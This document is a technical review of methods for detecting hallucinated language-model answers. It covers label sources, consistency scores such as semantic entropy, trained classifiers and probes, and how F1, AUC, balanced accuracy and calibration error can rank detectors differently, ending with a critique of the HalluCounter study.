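# Trained classifiers and consistency scores for detecting hallucinated language model answers

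## What the detectors do and where their labels come from

A large language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers call wrong or unsupported answers hallucinations. The model that writes the answers is the generator, and a detector is any method that gives each answer a score or a yes/no flag to separate hallucinations from other answers when the correct answer isn't available. Most detectors take one of two approaches. Some are classifiers trained on answers that people or other models have already marked right or wrong. Others compute a score without such labels, most often by asking the generator the same question several times and measuring how much its answers disagree.

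One quiz question illustrates the information available to each kind of detector. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) prints eight answers that a generator gave to a clue from the television show *Jeopardy!*. The clue asks for a machine that sends and receives letters or photos over a telephone line, and the reference answer is "A fax". Six of the eight answers are "Modem", one of them with "(Modulator-Demodulator)" added, and two are some version of "Fax machine". The study put every question to its generators ten times, so this example adds two invented answers, "Modem" and "Telegraph", to make ten. Of these ten answers, seven mean modem, two mean fax machine and one means telegraph.

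A text classifier receives the text of the question and one answer. A consistency score uses all ten answers, with no information about which is right. A score based on token probabilities uses the probability that the generator assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) while writing one particular "Modem" answer. A hidden-state probe uses the generator's internal activations, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute while producing each token. People use the reference answer only to label answers for a detector to learn from, or to measure afterwards how well the detector did. It is not part of any detector's input.

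### What counts as a hallucinated answer

A hallucinated answer is one that a labeller has marked as wrong against a reference answer or as unsupported by a given source text. These two labels can disagree, because an answer can be true but absent from the source text, or faithful to a source text that is itself wrong. In *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat hallucination as a relation between an answer and the evidence that a benchmark supplies. They argue that a detector's score therefore reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and that scores from two benchmarks can be compared directly only when their labels, units and metrics are compatible enough.

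Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, argue that the word "hallucination" is too broad. They single out confabulations: wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of the protein KRAS and sometimes a different one. Their score is not meant to catch other kinds of error, such as a common misconception that a model repeats from its training data. However, the labels in their tests mark every wrong answer, whatever its cause.

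String matching is the easiest way to produce such labels. The strict version accepts an answer only if it matches the reference. Looser versions count overlapping words, and the most common one, ROUGE-L, comes from evaluating summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, expresses its length as a share of each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares. Answers that score below a threshold, usually 0.3, count as hallucinated. If the reference is "A fax", the answer "Fax machine" has one of its two words in common with the reference, so it scores 0.5 and passes. "Facsimile machine or- Fax machine", an answer the generator actually wrote, is just as correct, but only one of its five words matches, so it scores 0.29 and fails. The wrong answer "A modem" would score 0.5 and pass because it shares the word "a" with the reference.

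The length effect matters most when testing detectors, because if long correct answers tend to be marked wrong, a detector that merely tracks length will appear to find hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of these labels, lists sensitivity to length and false word matches among the faults of ROUGE. In its human study, three annotators labelled 200 answers, deliberately including cases where ROUGE-L and a language model judge disagreed. Both methods caught about 96% of the answers that the annotators called wrong, but the annotators agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's flags, against 74% of the judge's. Disputed cases are harder than ordinary ones, so both methods would probably score higher on a random sample.

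The judge in that study was a language model that received the question, the reference and the generated answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. This is now the common way to label answers at scale, but the labels depend on how the judge's instruction is worded. Farquhar and colleagues ask GPT-4 whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. Urlana and colleagues tell their judge to pass an answer if the reference or a recognisable variant appears in it, even partially. The answer "fax or modem" passes under Urlana's instruction but could easily fail under Farquhar's.

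How often a judge agrees with human labels varies between studies. On 500 human-labelled answers, Urlana and colleagues found that string matching agreed with the annotators on 69.4%, while three language models each agreed on between 89.4% and 89.8%. They used the open model Qwen2.5-32B to label the rest of their data. If the annotators were right wherever they and the judge differed, a perfect detector would still appear to err on about one answer in ten. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) reports closer agreement. Two people relabelled 400 short answers, half of them correct. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, agreed with one person on 98.8% and with the other on 96.2%, and the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%. The studies used different question sets, instructions and judges, so the gap can't be attributed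 to any one of these.

Researchers must also decide how to label refusals. If the generator had replied "I don't know" to the fax clue, *The Illusion of Progress* would have counted the reply as hallucinated. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detection across several models, uses the same three judge categories (correct, wrong, declined) but groups refusals with correct answers, on the grounds that admitting uncertainty differs from being confidently wrong. Two studies of a generator that often declines could therefore train their detectors on opposite labels for the same replies.

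Researchers check the other two methods against human annotation, which is also noisy. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had annotators label 1,908 sentences from encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Two people labelled 201 of those sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.595 with three categories (accurate, minor error, major error) and 0.748 with two. *SelfCheckGPT* used the harsher label where they disagreed. Short factual answers are easier to label. Three annotators on the *HalluCounter* test set of 19,560 answers reached 0.83 on a related measure.

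Labels in published benchmarks can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compares human labels for summaries with labels from a GPT and a Gemini model, and has people adjudicate the conflicts. The adjudicators chose "hallucinated" in 82.93% of the conflicts on one dataset and 73.00% on the other, and the measured accuracy of both models rose with the new labels. Cases where both models agreed with the original label kept that label, so an error common to all three would not have been corrected.

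Papers also differ in what they label. Farquhar and colleagues label one extra answer, drawn at low temperature, a setting that favours the generator's most probable wording. Urlana and colleagues label each of the ten answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, label the question as a whole, counting it as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers pass a ROUGE-L threshold. The fax question would be labelled hallucinated under that rule, whereas labelling each answer separately gives eight hallucinated examples and two correct ones.

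### Scores that need no labels

The simplest untrained score uses one answer and the probabilities the generator gave to its tokens. For an answer of J tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_J, the average negative log-probability is

−(1/J) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_J).

A high value means the generator gave low probability to much of what it wrote. Suppose "Modem" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9. The score, using natural logarithms, is 0.23. If the generator then adds "(Modulator-Demodulator)" in six tokens of probability 0.99 each, the claim is the same, but the score drops to 0.07 because the near-certain tokens lower the average. Manakul and colleagues also compute a score from the least likely token alone, which is 0.36 in both cases.

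Dividing by J keeps long answers from scoring as uncertain just because they multiply more probabilities together. Farquhar and colleagues normalise in the same way, but concede that the practice has little theoretical justification despite some empirical success. A deeper problem is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. A generator can split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" with no uncertainty about the city.

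Comparing whole answers gets around this. *SelfCheckGPT*, an early and much-copied consistency method, does so with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller model that rates whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. The procedure starts with a main answer and N further samples, 20 in the original experiments. For each sentence of the main answer, the NLI model takes one sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and returns a raw score z_e for entailment and z_c for contradiction. The sentence's hallucination score is the average over the samples of

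exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).

The formula leaves out the neutral rating. This keeps each term between 0 and 1, but a sample that neither supports nor contradicts the sentence still raises or lowers the score.

When answers are short, the sentence being scored is the whole answer. Each of the ten replies to the fax clue can be treated in turn as the main answer, with the other nine as samples. An ideal NLI model would return 1 for a different machine and 0 for the same one. "Modem" would then contradict three of the other nine and score 0.33. "Fax machine" would contradict eight and score 0.89, although it is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) uses a similar score, the non-contradiction probability. Its method runs the NLI model in both directions for each pair, averages the two contradiction ratings and subtracts the average from 1, so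 high values mean confidence.

Semantic entropy summarises the set of answers in one number. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, which samples several answers, clusters those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the clusters. Two answers count as meaning the same if each entails the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when read as an answer to a question about the capital of France. The algorithm compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster and opens a new cluster when none fits. Ten answers take between 9 comparisons, if all agree, and 45, if all differ.

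Write P(c | x) for the probability that an answer to question x falls in meaning cluster c. Semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) · log P(c | x), summed over all clusters c.

In the full version P(c | x) comes from adding up the generator's probabilities for the sampled answers in the cluster and then rescaling so that the clusters sum to 1. The discrete version, which needs no access to probabilities, uses the share of samples in each cluster. For the fax question those shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms are

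−0.7 · ln 0.7 = 0.25, −0.2 · ln 0.2 = 0.32, −0.1 · ln 0.1 = 0.23.

The meanings of the ten answers have an entropy of about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, about 2.30, if every answer had a different one. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by that maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives a confidence of 0.65 here.

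Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so "Modem", "Fax machine" and "Telegraph" all receive 0.80. Any mistake in the clustering also affects the score. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The algorithm put the two answers in separate clusters, so the entropy was high even though the answers did not conflict.

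Sampling accounts for most of the computation in both methods. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as simply answering. The NLI comparisons add to this. A *SelfCheckGPT* passage has about eight sentences, so checking it against 20 samples takes about 160 comparisons. Token-probability scores require almost no computation beyond generating the answer, but many commercial interfaces do not return the probabilities, as Bouchard and Chauhan note. Terms for the level of model access a method needs vary. Manakul and colleagues call methods that need only text "black-box", those that need token probabilities "grey-box" and those that need activations "white-box", while Bouchard and Chauhan use "white-box" for methods that need token probabilities.

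### Detectors trained on labelled answers

A text classifier is usually a small pretrained language model such as BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, compared with billions in a typical generator. It is trained to read a question and answer as text and label the answer "hallucinated" or "correct". It needs nothing from the generator except the answer, and checking each new answer takes one pass through the small model. Training requires many labeled examples because the classifier has to learn from raw words which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. Urlana and colleagues had 24,665 training questions from *Jeopardy!* and 50,695 from a collection of science, mathematics and general knowledge sets, each with ten answers, which is so many that a machine has to label them.

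Their BERT, however, is a hybrid of a trained classifier and a consistency method. In the fullest version, its input is a paragraph containing the question, the answer and a sentence that lists six NLI ratings as numbers. Three ratings compare the answer with the question, and three are averages over its comparisons with the other nine answers. This classifier therefore also requires the repeated samples, and running it takes the compute of a consistency method plus one pass through BERT.

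Score-based classifiers take only the numbers. Chauhan and colleagues set the idea out formally: K untrained scores, each between 0 and 1, form a vector s, and training fits a function f from that vector to a single confidence. In the simplest case f is a logistic regression,

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K))),

and training sets the K weights and the constant b. Decision-tree methods can stand in for it and learn, for example, that low token probability matters only when the samples also disagree. With so few quantities to fit, labels go a long way. Chauhan and colleagues report gains from as few as 100 labelled answers, and in most of their short-answer settings logistic regression levelled off after 200 to 300. Access and cost depend on the scores that go in. If they include consistency scores, each question again needs the extra samples, ten in this study; the classifier's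 own arithmetic is negligible.

A hidden-state probe classifies an answer using the generator's internal activations, rather than the answer's text or repeated samples. While the generator processes an answer, each of its layers produces a vector of several thousand numbers at every token. The researcher picks a layer and a token, records the vector for each labelled answer, and fits a small classifier to these vectors. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) popularised the approach in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, with a probe for true and false statements. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), their probe was a network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which they tried on five different layers of two 32-layer models and tested each time on a topic left out of training.

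Later probes are often even simpler. Farquhar and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the final hidden state, with 400 training examples per dataset. Kossen and colleagues compare a position near the end of the answer with the last token of the question, where the probe can give a warning before the generator has written anything. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, since the generator computes the activations anyway. But only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so probes can't be used with most commercial services. Activations also have no fixed meaning across models, so every generator needs its own probe.

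### Training and agreement are separate questions

Detectors differ in whether they were fitted to labelled answers and in whether their input includes the agreement between repeated answers. All four combinations exist, so a detector can be both a trained classifier and a consistency score, or neither.

| Detector | Trained on labelled answers | Reads agreement | Access to the generator | Extra cost per answer |
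|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | No | No | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| NLI contradiction score | No | Yes | Text only | Further samples, NLI comparisons |
| Discrete semantic entropy | No | Yes | Text only | Further samples, clustering |
| Text classifier on question and answer | Yes | No | Text only | One pass through a small model |
| Classifier on consistency scores | Yes | Yes | Text only | Further samples, NLI comparisons |
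| Classifier on token-probability scores | Yes | No | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Hidden-state probe | Yes | No | Activations | Almost none |

If a classifier trained on consistency scores does better than semantic entropy on the same ten answers, training on labels has helped, though most of the classifier's performance may still come from measuring how much the answers agree. A hidden-state probe differs from semantic entropy in both its training and its input, so if it does better, the result alone doesn't show which difference was responsible.

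Some methods combine a trained classifier with a consistency score. Kossen and colleagues train a probe to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low, rather than whether an answer is correct. Training requires ten sampled answers per question, but no correct answers or hallucination labels. The trained probe then estimates from a single answer how much ten would have disagreed.

Li and colleagues fit no weights and describe their method as needing no extra training, but it depends on a calibration set of questions that the generator answers reliably, and finding those takes reference answers. For each of several untrained scores, they count how many calibration questions score at least as high as the new one. If 4 of 99 do, the new question gets a value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 0.05, for that score. The method flags the question when any of these values, ranked from smallest to largest,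 falls below the limit set for its rank. They choose the limits to cap the rate of false alarms. Using the simplest score to produce a yes/no flag usually takes labels too, because someone has to pick a threshold to decide whether a value such as 0.80 nats is high, and the usual way to pick a good one is to look at labelled answers.

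## How F1, AUC and balanced accuracy can rank the same detectors differently

Once a detector has a threshold, every answer in a labelled test set falls into one of the four groups in the confusion table. True positives (TP) are hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are hallucinated answers that it passes. False positives (FP) are correct answers that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are correct answers that it passes. F1 and balanced accuracy summarise these counts at one threshold, while AUC summarises how the detector's scores order the answers across all thresholds.

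Much of the disagreement between these metrics comes from the base rate, the share of answers in the test set that are hallucinated. The base rate varies with both the question set and the generator. Chauhan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's base rate was 11% on one factual set, HotpotQA, and 92% on another, SimpleQA. On one set of mathematics problems, 6% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers were wrong, compared with 60% of GPT-4o's.

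### Metrics at a single threshold

Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN). The true negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of correct answers that it passes, TN / (TN + FP). Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates. Each rate uses answers from only one class, so adding answers from the other class doesn't change it.

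Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, TP / (TP + FP). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

This formula leaves out true negatives, so F1 depends on which class counts as positive. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a confusion table of 1,000 cases where F1 is 0.73 with one class as positive and 0.98 with the other. Some studies report F1 for the hallucinated class alone. Others report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct answers, or weighted F1, which weights the two scores by the number of answers in each class.

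A hypothetical detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. If 870 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a base rate of 87%, it catches 696 of them and flags 26 of the 130 correct answers. Its precision is 696/722, or 0.96, and its F1 is 0.87. At a base rate of 17%, it catches 136 of 170 hallucinated answers and flags 166 of 830 correct ones. Precision drops to 0.45 and F1 to 0.58, although the detector's error rates are the same. The table compares this detector with a rule that flags every answer.

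| Metric | Needs a threshold | Moves with base rate | Detector at 87% / 17% | Flag everything at 87% / 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Yes | No | 0.80 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Precision | Yes | Yes | 0.96 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.17 |
| F1, hallucinated class | Yes | Yes | 0.87 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.29 |
| Macro F1 | Yes | Yes | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.15 |
| Weighted F1 | Yes | Yes | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.05 |
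| Balanced accuracy | Yes | No | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| AUC | No | No | Not fixed by one threshold | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | No | Yes | Not fixed by one threshold | 0.87 / 0.17 |

On a test set with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, all six threshold-based figures for the detector would be 0.80.

At the 87% base rate, flagging every answer gives a higher F1 than the detector's, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), a paper on which kinds of error each score can detect, gives the general formula for this F1 as 2π / (1 + π), where π is the base rate.

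Flagging everything can win because F1 rises whenever a newly flagged answer's chance of being hallucinated is more than half the current F1. The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged answers plus the number of hallucinated ones, so one more flag adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is hallucinated. For the example detector, half the current F1 is 44%. At the high base rate, the detector passes 278 answers, and 174 of them (63%) are hallucinated, so flagging them all improves F1. To beat the rule that flags everything at that base rate, a detector equally accurate on both classes would need to get more than 88.5% of each right.

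Two detectors can therefore swap ranks when only the proportion of hallucinated answers changes, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) demonstrates for F1. In the example, flagging every answer scores higher than the other detector when 87% of answers are hallucinated, but much lower when 17% are.

F1 and balanced accuracy can also disagree on a single test set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) compares two automated judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 model responses, of which 83 contain a violation. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. From the published counts, F1 is 0.45 for A and 0.47 for B, but balanced accuracy is 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B. Judge B misses 16 more violations but raises 64 fewer false alarms. Because the set contains so few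 violations, those false alarms lower precision substantially, and therefore F1.

Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge, but their argument concerns judges used to compare how often different models misbehave. The difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, and balanced accuracy ranks judges by exactly this factor. Someone who has to read every flagged answer cares instead about how many of the flags are correct. At a base rate of 17%, the example detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 but raises 166 false alarms while catching 136 hallucinations, and only precision or F1 reflects that. For this purpose, the test set needs the same base rate as the answers the detector will check in use.

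Papers often justify F1 as suited to skewed classes, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls it particularly useful for them. This is reasonable when hallucinations are rare, because a detector that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0 but an accuracy close to 1. But when most answers are hallucinated, F1 has the same weakness as accuracy, because a detector that flags every answer scores well.

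### Metrics that use every threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate (1 − TNR) at every threshold. AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores above a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half.

The ten answers to the fax clue are enough to calculate an AUC. Under the NLI contradiction score, the two correct answers, both "Fax machine", score 0.89. Of the eight hallucinated answers, the seven "Modem" answers score 0.33 and "Telegraph" scores 1.00. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one gives 16 pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher only in the two pairs that include "Telegraph", so the AUC is 2/16, or 0.125. Semantic entropy gives all ten answers the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. Test sets pool answers to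 many questions, so one question on which the generator repeats its mistake has only a small effect on the published AUC.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds. Average precision, a common estimate of the area under the curve, adds up the precision at each threshold multiplied by the increase in recall since the previous one. An uninformative score has precision close to the base rate at every threshold. It would therefore have an area of about 0.87 when 87% of the answers are hallucinated, whereas the same area would be excellent if only 17% were.

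Baygin and colleagues isolated the effect of the base rate by taking 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeating each negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1%. AUC was 0.866 in both sets, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. They caution that AUC's stability assumes the scores within each class don't change. A new dataset usually has different questions as well as a different base rate, and the different questions can change AUC.

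### A consistency check for published tables

AUC and balanced accuracy constrain each other when they come from the same score and the same answers. Any threshold puts a detector at one point on its ROC curve. The curve never falls as the false positive rate increases, so everywhere to the right of that point it is at least as high as the TPR. The area under it must include a rectangle with height TPR and width TNR, which gives

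AUC ≥ TPR × TNR.

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) also derives the upper limit on AUC, TPR + TNR − TPR × TNR. A detector with both rates at 0.80 can have an AUC anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the midpoint of this range, and it equals the AUC computed from the yes/no flags instead of the underlying scores.

Many tables give balanced accuracy without the two rates behind it. The product (1 − TPR) × (1 − TNR) can't be negative, and multiplying it out shows that TPR × TNR is at least TPR + TNR − 1. That sum is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so

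AUC ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

This version also holds for averages over several datasets if both averages use the same datasets and weights, because averaging both sides of an inequality preserves it. This argument doesn't extend to the bound with the product, because the average of TPR × TNR can be lower than the average TPR times the average TNR.

An average balanced accuracy of 0.85 therefore requires an average AUC of at least 0.70, or 0.69 after allowing for rounding to two decimals. If a table listed a balanced accuracy of 0.85 next to an AUC of 0.60, the two numbers could not come from the same score on the same answers. Urlana and colleagues report both metrics in *HalluCounter*, so readers can check their results this way. The check is weak when balanced accuracy is low, because a value of 0.60 requires an AUC of only 0.20.

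A failed check shows that the numbers are inconsistent, but not why. The researchers might have computed AUC with the score pointing the wrong way, which turns 0.70 into 0.30, or used different answers for the two columns. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops a broader family of tests for whether the described experiment could have produced the reported scores. Baygin and colleagues ran tests of this family on scores averaged over five folds of a dataset. The scores passed when tested as averages but failed when tested as scores from one pooled test set. A reader therefore has to know how a table's scores were averaged before calling them inconsistent.

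### Where the threshold comes from

F1 tends to favour trained classifiers, because training gives them a threshold suited to the data. A classifier usually outputs a probability and flags answers above 0.5, and training fits its probabilities to the base rate of the training answers. If 87% of the training answers were hallucinated, a classifier that has learned nothing else will give every answer a probability of 0.87 and flag them all. On a test set with the same base rate, its F1 is 0.93. A classifier that has learned more will leave an answer unflagged only if the evidence in its input is at least 6.7 times (0.87/0.13) as likely for a correct answer as for a hallucinated one.

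An untrained score has no such connection to the labels, and even if it lies between 0 and 1, it may not be a probability of hallucination. A threshold of 0.5 on the contradiction score would accept the wrong answer "Modem". If the example detector were given a strict threshold, so that it caught only 30% of the 870 hallucinated answers and flagged 2 of the 130 correct ones, its F1 would fall from 0.87 to 0.46. Its AUC would stay the same, at 0.64 or higher, because the order of the answers wouldn't change. In a table of F1 scores, this detector would rank far below the classifier that flags everything, even though that classifier's AUC is only 0.50.

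AUC and F1 can rank detectors very differently in practice. *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, ranked them by AUC and by F1 at a threshold of 0.5, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.35 on its hardest images. One detector had an AUC of 0.81 but caught just 12% of the generated images, because it scored nearly all images, real and generated, below 0.5. Its balanced accuracy at that threshold was at most 0.56. Another detector ranked second by F1 even though it wrongly flagged 59% of the real images. *SENTRA* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, avoids the problem by reporting F1 only for trained methods and using AUC for its main comparison.

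The alternative is to choose each method's threshold on labelled validation answers and then test the method on different ones. *HalluScan* (2026) does this for its F1 scores. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) sets one threshold per method on 100 validation samples and keeps it fixed for all later tests. Belikova and Rykov treat the thresholding step as part of what a benchmark score measures, and ask researchers to report how they set the threshold.

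The rule for choosing the threshold also affects F1. In a simulated example with 2,000 validation cases, 2,000 test cases and a base rate of 10%, Baygin and colleagues applied five rules to the same scores. The threshold with the best validation F1 gave a test F1 of 0.74 and a recall of 0.78. A rule that required a recall of at least 0.95 on the validation set gave a test F1 of 0.52. Both thresholds are valid, but if a table used one rule for trained classifiers and another for untrained scores, the differences between them would partly reflect the rules.

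When most answers are hallucinated, F1 can hide differences between detectors even if each threshold is chosen to maximise it. Chauhan tested this on untrained consistency and token-probability scores, with three generators, four question sets and about 500 answers for each combination. In the six combinations where roughly two-thirds or more of the answers were hallucinated, no threshold on either kind of score had a better F1 than flagging everything. Tuning thresholds this way would therefore give all the untrained scores nearly the same F1 on these sets, whatever their AUC. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that flagging everything maximises expected F1 in the extreme case where a classifier gives every example the same score.

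Chauhan instead uses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the base rate. He chose this threshold on the same answers he analysed, which can make results look better than they would on new data. He therefore repeated the analysis with thresholds fitted on four-fifths of the answers and applied to the rest. The main conclusion changed in one of twelve cases.

### Calibration error

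A detector can rank answers well and still output misleading probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far those probabilities are from the observed hallucination rates. It groups answers into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width. Each bin's gap is the difference between the average predicted probability and the share of answers that are hallucinated. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a bin holds 100 answers, each given a probability of 0.9, and 70 of them are hallucinated, the gap is 0.2.

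Baygin and colleagues compared three versions of the same predictions, one with probabilities pulled towards 0.5, one well calibrated and one with probabilities pushed towards 0 and 1. All three had an AUC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.769 at a threshold of 0.5. Their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.106, 0.013 and 0.094. Using 20 bins instead of 10 raised the ECE of the well-calibrated version to 0.019, so small differences in ECE between papers may reflect only the binning.

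The same separation holds for real text classifiers. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to detect hallucinations and then rescaled its outputs. The rescaling changed its probabilities but not its accuracy or F1, because no answer crossed the 0.5 threshold.

Detectors trained on labels are clearly better calibrated than untrained scores. Chauhan and colleagues found that untrained scores were often poorly calibrated even when their AUC was reasonable, while the best classifier trained on those scores never had an ECE above 0.06. But a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a detector is useful. A detector that assigns every answer a probability of 0.87 on a test set with an 87% base rate has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't separate correct answers from hallucinated ones.

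### Test sets with few correct answers

AUC doesn't shift systematically with the base rate, but it becomes very noisy when one class is small. Suppose a test has 200 answers, of which only 5 are correct. These make 975 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, but every pair includes one of the same five correct answers, so each of those five determines a fifth of the AUC. If odd phrasing moves one of them from the lowest score in the set to the highest, AUC drops by 0.20, which is larger than most published differences between detectors. The tests in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) had between 5 and 12 correct answers each, and their 95% intervals for AUC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide.

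Balanced accuracy has the same problem because half of it is the TNR, which is measured on only the five correct answers. A detector that leaves four of the five unflagged has a measured TNR of 0.80, but the 95% Wilson interval is 0.38 to 0.96. F1 for the hallucinated class hardly changes with the number of correct answers flagged, because there can be at most five false positives. That stability doesn't make F1 more useful here, since flagging all 200 answers would already score 0.99.

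## BERT and decision-tree classifiers in the HalluCounter study

Urlana and colleagues built HalluCounter, a detector trained on labelled answers to predict hallucination from the agreement between repeated answers. They trained one version with BERT and another with decision trees, and tested both on answers from six generators. The two versions separate hallucinated from correct answers about equally well when given the same numbers as input. BERT does clearly better only when it is also given the text of the question and answer, which the trees never receive. HalluCounter outperforms SelfCheckGPT, one of the untrained scores in the study, by about 0.10 in F1 but by less than 0.01 in AUC.

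### Questions, generators and labels

The study's dataset, HalluCounterEval, has 2,741 test clues from *Jeopardy!*, in six categories from arts and humanities to sports. It also has four question sets from the data-sharing site Kaggle: two of mathematics problems (MathQA and MathQSA), one of science questions (SciQ) and one of general knowledge (GK). MathQA has 3,665 test questions, but GK has only 73. The published Kaggle results are unweighted averages over the four sets, so one GK question counts as much as about 50 MathQA questions.

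The generators are open models from 2023 and 2024: TinyLlama-1.1B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. Each answered every question ten times at temperature 1. The researchers prompted the models to give only the answer and capped each answer at 32 tokens. That is long enough for answers to quiz clues but leaves almost no room for working through a mathematics problem. Another test set contains equal numbers of answers from each of the six generators.

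The researchers labelled the answers twice, once by string matching and once with Qwen2.5-32B as judge, and trained separate classifiers on each set of labels. They also had people label the answers to 1,956 questions, 956 from *Jeopardy!* and 1,000 from the Kaggle sets. These answers also come from a mix of generators. The researchers used the human labels only for testing, so the classifiers in that test were still trained on machine labels.

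The paper doesn't say whether each generator had its own classifier or all six shared one, so the results by generator can't show how well a detector transfers from one model to another.

### Six ratings and two classifiers

Both classifiers start from the same six NLI ratings, which a version of DeBERTa produces for every answer: entailment, neutrality and contradiction against the question, and the averages of the same three against the other answers. If c_ij is the contradiction rating between answers i and j, then the average contradiction of answer i among k answers is

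C_i = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ c_ij, summed over all j ≠ i.

The averages for entailment and neutrality have the same form. The three averages hold much the same information as the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, which combines entailment and contradiction into one score with a fixed formula. HalluCounter keeps the three averages separate, and its classifiers learn in training how much weight to give each one.

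The decision-tree detector is a trained classifier, although the paper calls it "statistical". A decision tree splits the training answers by whether a feature, such as average contradiction, exceeds a threshold, and then splits each resulting group again. Training uses the hallucination labels to set every threshold. The detector uses voting to merge the outputs of single trees and two forms of gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

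BERT accepts only text, so the researchers write the ratings in a sentence, each after its name, for example "neutral score:" followed by a number. BERT's tokenizer breaks a number such as 0.8731 into a zero, a point and fragments of the remaining digits. BERT therefore has to learn from examples that 0.87 is more than 0.12, whereas a decision tree compares the two values directly. The researchers didn't tune the training settings for either classifier.

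The HalluCounter study trained a BERT classifier and a decision-tree classifier on five sets of ratings: contradiction only, entailment and contradiction, the three question–answer ratings, the three answer–answer ratings, and all six. It also trained BERT alone on all six ratings plus the text of the question and answer.

HalluCounter also flags a question as a whole if the classifier flags at least half of the answers to it. Its "confidence" is the share of answers for which the classifier's result matches the result for the question. The average confidence of over 90% reported in the abstract therefore measures how uniform the flags are, not how often they are right. A detector that flagged every answer would have 100% confidence. HalluCounter had 100% confidence on Llama-3-70B's *Jeopardy!* answers, although the best AUC for those answers under Qwen's labels was 0.78.

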